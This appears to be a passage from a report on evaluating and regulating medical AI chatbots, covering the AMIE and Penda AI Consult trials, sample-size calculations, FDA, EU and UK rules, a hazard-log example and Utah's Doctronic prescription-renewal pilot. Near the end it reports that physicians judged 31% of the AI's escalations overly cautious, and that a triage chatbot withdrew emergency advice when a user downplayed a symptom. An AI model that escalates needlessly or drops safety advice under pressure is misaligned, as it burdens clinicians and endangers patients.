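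However, the clinicians could read AMIE's list before they made their own diagnosis. Clinicians who had read the transcript said in 57% of 44 surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients. Some of the agreement may therefore come from AMIE's influence on the clinicians.

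Schaekermann (2026) announced the AMIE study's publication for Google in October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Patients and clinicians described better-prepared visits, but the study had no comparison group of similar patients who had ordinary visits, so it can't establish that AMIE improved relationships.

AMIE's stopping rules applied to single chats, but a pilot also needs a rule for stopping the whole study. Suppose the team will pause if supervisors have to stop at least two of the first 50 chats. If the true rate of chats that need stopping is 10%, the team will pause 97% of the time. If it is only 1%, they will pause unnecessarily about 9% of the time, which is acceptable for the sake of catching a dangerous system early.

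Before a trial, the developer also needs a form of supervision that ordinary clinics could staff. Having a physician watch every chat saves no physician time. Brodeur and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement for Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, in which a physician has to rate each reply within 15 minutes.

### Penda's results on errors and on patients

In 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Access to the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. GPT-4.1 also graded visits, but relying on its ratings would have overstated the benefit. They showed a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors and a 22% reduction in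 treatment errors, compared with 16% and 13% in the physicians' ratings.

OpenAI funded that study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the randomized trial that followed, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis. In that trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

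The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

| | 2025 rollout | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' work | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher, of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
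| Patient outcome | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Was the difference in patient outcome significant? | No | No |
| Patients without outcome data | About 61% | About 1% |

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly lower in the group without the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other. If its patients were more likely to have a treatment failure regardless of clinician, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is sound, but the result is weak evidence of a benefit because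 its direction depends on the adjustment.

One possible reason better work didn't clearly lead to better outcomes is that the notes improved more than the care did. Reviewers judged diagnoses and plans from the record, and AI Consult makes it easy to copy its suggestions into the record. When the researchers looked at specific treatments, such as antibiotics for fever or drugs for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, they found no significant differences. Spending on antibiotics did fall by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

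Clinicians also did not follow much of the advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. Penda had used coaching and feedback to encourage use during the main part of the 2025 study. The trial added no incentives, so it is a better guide to what happens when a clinic turns on a tool without doing more to encourage its use.

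Individual successes are compatible with the trial's result. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer heard an unusual heart sound in a baby and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Such a case matters greatly to one family, but it barely changes an average across thousands of patients, and an untreated defect might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days. The story also can't show how often the tool misled other clinicians.

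Summaries of the trial overstate its findings most on safety. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says that the tool was safe, and so does the trial's abstract. Reviewers found no link between the tool and any of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths. Fourteen patients were hospitalized or died with the tool, compared with 17 without it. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from 70% lower odds to 94% higher. Agweyu and colleagues are more accurate in their discussion, where they state that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and does not show that care was equally safe with and without the tool.

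### Choosing what to compare and what to count

The choice of comparator can determine whether a trial's result looks favorable. Hwang (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, reports a trial with 45 dialysis patients in South Korea. One group used a chatbot that took account of their own clinical data, one used a general version with the same knowledge base, and one had standard care. After four weeks, users of the personalized chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about medication and diet than users of the general one, but they did not differ significantly from patients with standard care. Without the standard-care group, the trial's only main finding would have been favorable. With 14 patients completing the study in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hwang estimates that a full trial would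 need 50 to 55 per group.

A system can also look better than the alternatives if a trial compares it only with a weak one. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which a therapy chatbot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. This is useful evidence for someone who would otherwise wait, but it does not show that the chatbot could replace a therapist.

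Clinician errors are quick to measure, but a claim about patient safety needs an outcome that matters to patients. Researchers often combine several kinds of events to get enough of them, as Penda's trial did. Like an average benchmark score, a combined outcome can hide serious harms. If the system prevented 20 return visits and caused two deaths, total treatment failures would fall by 18. The trial report should therefore give each kind of event separately.

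A trial can randomize patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomizing patients requires the fewest participants and suits a chatbot that patients use alone. It works badly for a tool that teaches clinicians, because they may apply what they have learned to patients in the other group. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn, since the share of their visits that triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the 2025 study. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomized clinicians, though those at the same clinic could still share advice, and a software error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Randomizing whole clinics reduces this mixing between groups but requires more patients.

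Penda's experience with an earlier version of AI Consult shows how much the choice of reviewers matters. Its own quality team audited 100 cases and rated none of the advice unsafe. Trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 records of that version with a detailed questionnaire for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%) and rated 37 of those as major safety concerns.

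Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the first team would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding nothing in the 99 cases it could rate. The two teams probably applied different standards, although the cases and prompts may have differed too. The same review also found that the tool's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67.

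In the later trial, two physicians from an expert panel assessed each possible treatment failure without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third settled disagreements. Research assistants, who also didn't know patients' groups, phoned them on days 3 and 14. A separate safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

Active follow-up like this is better than waiting for complaints. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that a European hospital tested with 28 physicians for a month and then opened to all staff. The 1,028 people who went on to use it sent less voluntary feedback than the physicians had during the pilot. A drop in reports after a launch may therefore only mean that people are reporting fewer of the problems they see.

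### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose severe harm affects 1% of patients and a hospital hopes that a system will reduce this to 0.5%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the system. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. To detect a reduction from 1% to 0.5%, a trial needs about 4,700 patients per group.

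If the trial randomizes clinics instead of patients, it needs more, because patients at the same clinic share staff, equipment and local diseases. The intra-clinic correlation (ICC) measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for no more alike than patients of different clinics to 1 for identical. The number of patients has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × ICC

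With 100 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99. Each group in the trial then needs about 9,300 patients from 93 clinics.

| Fall in the rate of harm | Patients per group, randomizing patients | Patients per group, randomizing clinics of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 860 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 9,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 94,000 |

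The number of clinics can matter more than the number of patients. With eight clinics per group and an ICC of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients would give no more statistical power than about 800 independent patients per group (8 / 0.01). Penda has only 16 clinics, so a simple trial that randomized them could not have detected a fall from 1% to 0.5%, however long it ran. Randomizing 103 clinicians instead was sensible.

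The same formula shows why Penda's trial may have missed a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The 2025 study found about 15% fewer errors. Even if clinicians' errors caused every treatment failure, 15% fewer errors would lower the failure rate only to 1.7%. Detecting that drop would take about 32,000 patients per group, or 48,000 with the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed, and the trial had about 4,700.

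A trial intended to show that a system is no more dangerous than existing care needs a different sample-size calculation, which starts with deciding how large an increase in harm to rule out. If severe harm affects 1% of patients in both groups, ruling out a rise to 1.5% takes about 6,200 patients per group with 80% power. For rare events, the numbers soon become impractical. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to study serious adverse events, but decided against it after simulations suggested that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

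### What the reporting standards make researchers disclose

Three sets of guidelines help readers judge clinical studies of AI. Each adds questions about the AI system to the usual ones about patients and statistics.

| Standard | Applies to | What researchers have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Small, early studies in live care | How users interacted with the system and how often they followed it, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and any changes to the system during the study |
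| SPIRIT-AI | The plan for a trial, written before it starts | The version under test, how the system will get its data, what happens if data are poor or missing, and how its output will feed into decisions |
| CONSORT-AI | The report of a finished trial | The version used, the skills its users needed, how they used its output, an analysis of its errors, and whether others can get access to it |

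Comparing the plan with the final report can also reveal whether researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the data.

Agweyu and colleagues reported their trial according to CONSORT-AI. Their report identifies the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and gives its settings and the location of the full prompt, so a buyer can check whether a product is the one the researchers tested. Buyers can't make this check for half of the trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, because the reports leave out the model version.

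The AMIE report followed another guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, but it discloses the switch of models halfway through the study, which is the kind of change DECIDE-AI covers. Following a reporting standard gives readers the information they need to notice flaws such as too small a sample or an unfair comparator, but it does not prevent those flaws.

### The cost of waiting for trials

Many people have good reason to want these systems sooner. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the OECD's mostly rich member countries average 3.9. OpenAI argues that models often outperform experts on tasks such as diagnostic reasoning, yet health care remains slow to adopt them. If a system would save lives, each month of delay leads to preventable deaths, although nobody can identify which patients it would have saved.

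Many patients have already used chatbots for their own health, including almost a quarter of the AMIE participants. Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now, but this advice will not stop people who have no affordable alternative.

These are strong arguments against demanding that a system match a team of specialists before anyone may use it, but weaker arguments against trials. A trial can compare the system with whatever help people usually have, so nobody in the control group loses care they would otherwise have had. In a place without doctors, that help might be a pharmacist, a relative, a public chatbot or nothing.

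Poor access is only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Those patients needed better care, so a new tool would help people like them only if it improved care in practice.

Penda's figures give an idea of how many patients a trial may harm by withholding a tool from its control group. The adjusted results suggest that AI Consult prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If so, it would have prevented about 23 failures among the 4,654 patients in the control group. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, or at least 365,000 a year. At that volume, the trial's range of uncertainty, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, means anywhere from about 4,700 fewer failures a year to 365 more. The benefit to future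 patients of resolving that uncertainty far outweighs the harm to those who took part, though this trial only narrowed it.

Much of the delay is also avoidable. Penda's trial recruited all its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days, but the results appeared in a journal almost 11 months after the last follow-up was due. Researchers could release results sooner, and developers could prepare the trial during silent running.

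Early use without a trial is easiest to defend when people have no other source of care, the system's task is limited and a mistake is unlikely to cause lasting harm. It is hardest to defend when the system might persuade someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to a nearby hospital. In cases between these, a health service that can't introduce a system everywhere at once can choose at random which clinics get it first. The later clinics, which would have had to wait anyway, serve as the comparison group.

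## The evidence regulators require

Whether a developer must give a regulator any of this evidence depends mainly on the product's intended use. A company can sell a language model as a general chatbot without showing a device regulator how it handles a medical emergency. If the company sells the same model as a tool that tells patients whether to call an ambulance, the tool is a medical device, and the company must show that it is safe. A simulated benchmark can be part of that evidence in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but none of the three has said that a score alone would be enough for a tool of this kind.

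### One model sold three ways

US law, as quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), defines a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. A maker can't settle whether a product is a device with a disclaimer alone. Under its policy for low-risk wellness products, such as fitness and sleep trackers, the FDA also considers advertising, the user interface and what the software does. The policy doesn't cover products that give treatment guidance or direct users to take a specific clinical action.

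Suppose a company sells one model in three forms. Its general chatbot helps with writing, code and everyday questions, and the company makes no medical claims for it. Its tool for doctors takes a patient's symptoms and laboratory values and lists possible diagnoses, with sources. Its app for patients asks about symptoms and advises whether to go to an emergency department. All three might give the same answer about the same headache, and a benchmark that tested only the model would give them the same score. Their legal positions differ:

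| Product | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical claims | Normally not a device | Normally not a device | Normally not a device |
| Diagnosis lists for doctors | Not a device if it meets four criteria | Device | Device |
| Emergency advice for patients | Device | Device, probably in the highest risk class | Device |

### US rules for doctors' tools

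Congress took some decision-support software out of the device definition in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
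3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

The company's tool for doctors could meet all four. The patient app fails the third, because its user is not a health professional.

Small changes can turn an exempt tool into a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA town hall held in March 2026, gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency will oversee. Officials attributed the difference to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion,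 which gets worse when a doctor has no time to consider other information.

The January guidance also loosened the rules. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), both device lawyers, note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment. They think the FDA used to be too strict with low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices a day after first issuing the January guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

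The exemption relies on a doctor's ability to check a recommendation, but a doctor may not notice when the tool leaves something out. Omissions were the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM study. The FDA has not reviewed exempt tools, so a hospital buying one has to get any evidence of safety, including benchmark scores, from the vendor or its own tests.

### What the FDA asks of a device

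A device reaches the US market by one of three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials. An emergency-advice chatbot has no obvious equivalent on the market, so it would probably need to go through De Novo or premarket approval.

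The FDA has few precedents for generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but that most do not use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one that does, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, but it relies on a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it. A later MedTech Dive article states that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts could be right if UpDoc had been cleared but was not yet on sale. UpDoc is not a precedent for a model that decides by itself whether a patient needs an ambulance.

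The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, first met in November 2024. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the committee recommended looking at how performance varies between populations and settings, how often a system makes things up, and its sensitivity and specificity on the device's own tasks. The committee also thought studies of how untrained people use such products might be needed. The Oxford study later showed the need for such studies, because participants using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone.

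In August 2026, the FDA published its most detailed thinking so far on how to assess AI devices. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the central idea, a "competency-based approach" modeled on how doctors are evaluated. A device's maker would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, and keep checking the device after launch.

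Innolitics gives the fullest account of the benchmarks. The FDA lists ten things the benchmarks might test, depending on the device, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's scope, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when the wording changes. For emergencies, the FDA would count both missed emergencies and false alarms, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would also score badly. The maker would test the finished product against pass marks set in advance.

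A language model could do the grading, but it would have to be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the underlying model. Many current scores would probably not meet this condition. For example, OpenAI supplied both the model and the grader for its own HealthBench results and for MAI-DxO's score of 85.5%.

Benchmarks alone might not show how a device performs in real use, so the paper adds five kinds of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigor:

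1. tests on past patients' data
2. silent running
3. consultations with patient actors
4. clinicians' review of real cases
5. prospective studies, including randomized trials

Simulated patients would therefore count mainly towards the benchmarks, though the FDA would allow some synthetic data in the first kind of confirmation where real data are scarce. The requirements, including whether a device needs a prospective study, would depend on how strongly the software directs the user's actions and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the FDA's examples, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on this scale, and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

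None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency expects in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the two stages resemble the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that sample size remains unsettled. For now, a device maker has to agree with the FDA on its evidence case by case.

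### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended use, as shown by the label, instructions and sales material. It has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a doctor can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a device in class IIa or above. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On a plain reading, the emergency app is in class III. For all these classes, an independent certification organization called a notified body has to assess the product before sale.

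The maker also has to produce a clinical evaluation. For software, EU guidance divides this into three questions: whether there is a sound scientific link between the software's output and the patient's condition, whether the software processes its input correctly and reliably, and whether its output achieves the intended clinical benefit in the intended patients. A simulated benchmark can help answer the second question, but it is weak evidence on the third because no patient has used the product. For class III devices, the maker normally has to run a clinical investigation (a study in people), and it has to keep collecting clinical data after launch.

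The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body. The duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Makers have to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, and a simulated benchmark could be one of those tests if it fits the intended purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The later date generally applies to medical devices. But the Act also lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone high-risk use, so the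 maker of an emergency app should plan for 2027 unless a regulator confirms otherwise.

The overlap between the two laws may shrink. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. For now, the delay does not exempt makers from the device regulation, which already requires clinical evidence.

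### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, and a product's intended purpose again determines whether it counts as one. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Great Britain's core rules date from 2002 and follow an older EU system that put much software in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. These makers still need a clinical evaluation, but no outside body has to check it before sale. Buyers should ask for the evaluation because the mark on the product doesn't show who reviewed the evidence. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes.

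In England, health software used in the NHS must also meet two standards, even when it is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organization that puts the software into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the software is safe enough for its setting.

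Neither standard prescribes a benchmark or a pass mark. A manufacturer can cite a simulated test in its safety case as evidence that a particular control works. The hospital then has to consider its own patients, staff and procedures, which the manufacturer's test can't cover. For example, if a triage tool sends urgent cases to an inbox that nobody reads at night, the hospital has to find and fix that problem, even if the tool scored well.

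This division of work bears on a current American dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is strong for the model, which a hospital can't inspect, but much weaker for problems like the unread inbox.

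For the emergency app, the position in late 2026 is:

| | What a simulated benchmark could support | What else the maker or user needs |
|---|---|---|
| US | Performance tests of the finished device | Evidence agreed with the FDA, probably including real users or patients |
| EU | Technical performance, and later the AI Act's accuracy and robustness tests | Clinical evaluation, normally a clinical investigation, and a notified body's assessment |
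| UK | Technical performance, and evidence for controls in the hazard log | Clinical evaluation, plus safety cases from both maker and user in the NHS in England |

### A hazard log entry for a missed emergency

Device makers in all three places commonly manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. They keep the records it requires in a risk management file, which includes a working hazard log. Each entry in the log describes how a fault could lead to an injury and what the maker has done to prevent that.

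The example below uses the patient from the start of this report, who has a headache and doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds. All the numbers are invented. The maker expects 100,000 conversations a year, 500 of which will involve an emergency. Before testing, it sets a limit of one death or lasting disability per 100,000 conversations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The app gives reassuring advice without checking for warning signs |
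| Cause | The patient leaves out a symptom and the model does not ask about it |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with bleeding around the brain is told to rest at home |
| Severity | Death or permanent disability |
| Risk before control | 4 serious harms per 100,000 conversations |
| Control | Fixed questions about warning signs, and an emergency message that the model cannot withdraw |
| Evidence that the control is in place | Software tests show that the questions appear in every headache conversation |
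| Evidence that the control works | Simulated emergencies, then tests with people |
| Risk after control | To be filled in from the tests |
| Review | After any change to the model, the questions or the intended users |

The benchmark supplies the first estimate of risk. In 500 varied simulated emergencies, the app missed 40, or 8%. Clinicians estimate that one missed patient in ten would suffer serious harm because of the delay. The probability of serious harm in any one conversation is therefore:

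0.005 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.00004

This is 4 per 100,000, four times the limit. Only the 8% comes from the benchmark. The product of the first two numbers is P1, the probability of the hazardous situation, and the last number is P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm.

The maker adds the control and runs 500 new simulated emergencies. The app misses five, or 1%, which lowers the estimate to 0.5 serious harms per 100,000 conversations. This estimate is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 2.3%, or about 1.2 harms per 100,000 conversations, so the true risk could still be above the limit.

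The simulated patients may also have answered the new questions more carefully than people would. The maker therefore tests the app with 200 people acting out emergencies, and it misses six, or 3%. The estimate rises to 1.5 harms, and the app fails. The recordings show that people skipped the questions when the app put them in a long message. The maker changes them to separate yes-or-no buttons that users must press before getting advice. In a new test with 600 people, the app misses four. The estimate falls to 0.33 harms, and the top of the confidence interval, about 0.85, is also under the limit.

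The entry still depends on the clinicians' one-in-ten estimate. If the true figure is one in five, the top of the interval is about 1.7 and the app no longer clearly passes. The log should record where that estimate came from and who will check it against real cases.

ISO 14971 also requires the maker to look for new risks that a control creates. If the warning questions send 3% of the other 99,500 users to hospital unnecessarily, they cause about 3,000 trips a year, or six for every real emergency. The risk of unnecessary trips needs its own entry and its own limit.

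### Do general chatbots escape the rules?

People can ask a general chatbot the same question about a headache that they would ask the emergency app, yet the chatbot's maker needs no hazard log for the answer. This gives companies a perverse incentive, because they take on all the duties above if they build and test a narrow emergency tool but may avoid them by letting a general product answer the same questions without making a medical claim.

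US regulators have not yet clarified which AI tools count as medical devices. The January guidance does not directly address medical chatbots, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. When the FDA's advisory committee discussed mental health devices in November 2025, its chair excluded broadly available AI tools from the meeting's focus, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the August paper does not explain which functions are devices.

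Health features make the line between information and diagnosis harder to defend, since a user with chest pain is unlikely to care which one the advice counts as. OpenAI has described ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but promotes it for health questions. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health advised on whether to go to an emergency department when researchers asked.

There are reasonable objections to a rule covering any software that can answer a medical question. Such a rule would also cover search engines, and if makers responded by blocking medical answers, people without a doctor could be worse off. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to exclude functions that do not meet the legal definition of a medical device, and warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access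 to useful tools.

A narrower rule could meet much of this objection. Regulators could leave general chatbots alone but treat a feature as a device when its maker promotes it for personal health advice and it tells users how urgently to seek care. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper proposes judging how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. At present, that principle would help rank the risk of products already classed as devices. Using it to decide which products are devices would close more of the gap, though that might require a change in the law.

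### Are the rules too slow?

Developers, by contrast, complain that regulation is too slow. The FDA's target for deciding on a 510(k) is 90 days of its own review time, so a model that changes every month could be three versions out of date by the decision. Policy takes even longer. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. Formal rules for generative AI could also take years.

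The US partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what result each change must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The first plans appeared in 2020, before Congress formally authorized such plans.

Checking product updates may be the best regulatory use of a simulated benchmark. If the simulator ranks versions correctly, the maker can run the old and new versions on the same cases overnight and block the update if the new version misses more emergencies. The maker also needs some cases that its engineers have never seen, or they may tune the product to the test.

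A plan works less well when another company controls the model, because that company may change it without notice in ways the device maker did not foresee. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance warning of updates. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which model developers could give it confidential technical information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorize the model for medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

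Fixing the model version also weakens the complaint about monthly changes, which are partly a commercial choice. Patients gain little from an update that nobody has checked, though with a fixed version they may wait longer for a real improvement.

The bigger proposal is to accept less evidence before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA asked for views on this in August, and the paper as a whole drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports the idea, arguing that a study before launch covers one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

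Monitoring after launch can catch common failures, but rare ones are harder to find. If one conversation in 200 is an emergency and the app misses 1% of emergencies, it misses one emergency in every 20,000 conversations. A clinician who reviewed 500 random conversations a month would find one about every 40 months on average. Monitoring could replace some of the evidence required before launch only if reviewers looked specifically for likely emergencies and found out what happened to those patients.

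## Safeguards and monitoring once patients use it

Any system that patients use will make some mistakes, so its operator needs safeguards to keep those mistakes from causing harm and monitoring to count the ones that still do. The best-known safeguard is to have a doctor check the output, but doctors in trials have followed much of the wrong advice and ignored much of the correct advice. Monitoring depends heavily on people reporting harm: an alarm that detects a doubling of severe harm within four weeks 88% of the time becomes nearly useless if people report only a tenth of the cases.

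Utah has been publicly testing most of these safeguards since January 2026. Residents can renew some prescriptions through an AI service run by Doctronic, under an agreement in which the state suspends certain licensing rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4.

### Limits on scope

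Limiting the system's scope keeps it away from tasks where a mistake could easily be serious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

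Such a limit fails if the list of permitted tasks doesn't match the principle behind it. In May, the same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) stated that the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself asked for a blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and recommended removing the heart rhythm drug flecainide. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that one drug has been removed from the list but doesn't name it.

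The scope of a tool also tends to grow after it is in use. Doctronic hopes to add drugs once its system has proved safe. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the first version received.

### Fixed rules for danger signs

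A fixed rule is ordinary software that runs the same way every time, whatever the language model outputs. It can catch a danger sign that the model misses. Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Before each renewal of these drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants Doctronic to ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" should send the request to a physician.

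The rule works only if the patient notices the sign and reports it. Someone who takes iron tablets may assume the tablets explain the black stools. The rule also can't act on facts the system doesn't have. A patient whose kidneys have got worse since the last visit may feel well and truthfully answer "no" to every question. Nonalgorithmic quotes a 2026 article in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The article reports finding nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

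The model should not be able to withdraw advice once a rule has triggered it. In the SIM-UT test, the triage chatbot withdrew its advice when a user played down a symptom.

### Handing over to a person

A system can hand over cases that it recognizes as too difficult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's chatbot transfers the patient to a doctor when a request needs more attention. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. According to TechTarget, the AI escalated 28% of cases in the pilot's first five months. Physicians agreed with 69% of those escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious, which works out to about 19 justified and nine unnecessary escalations per 100 cases.

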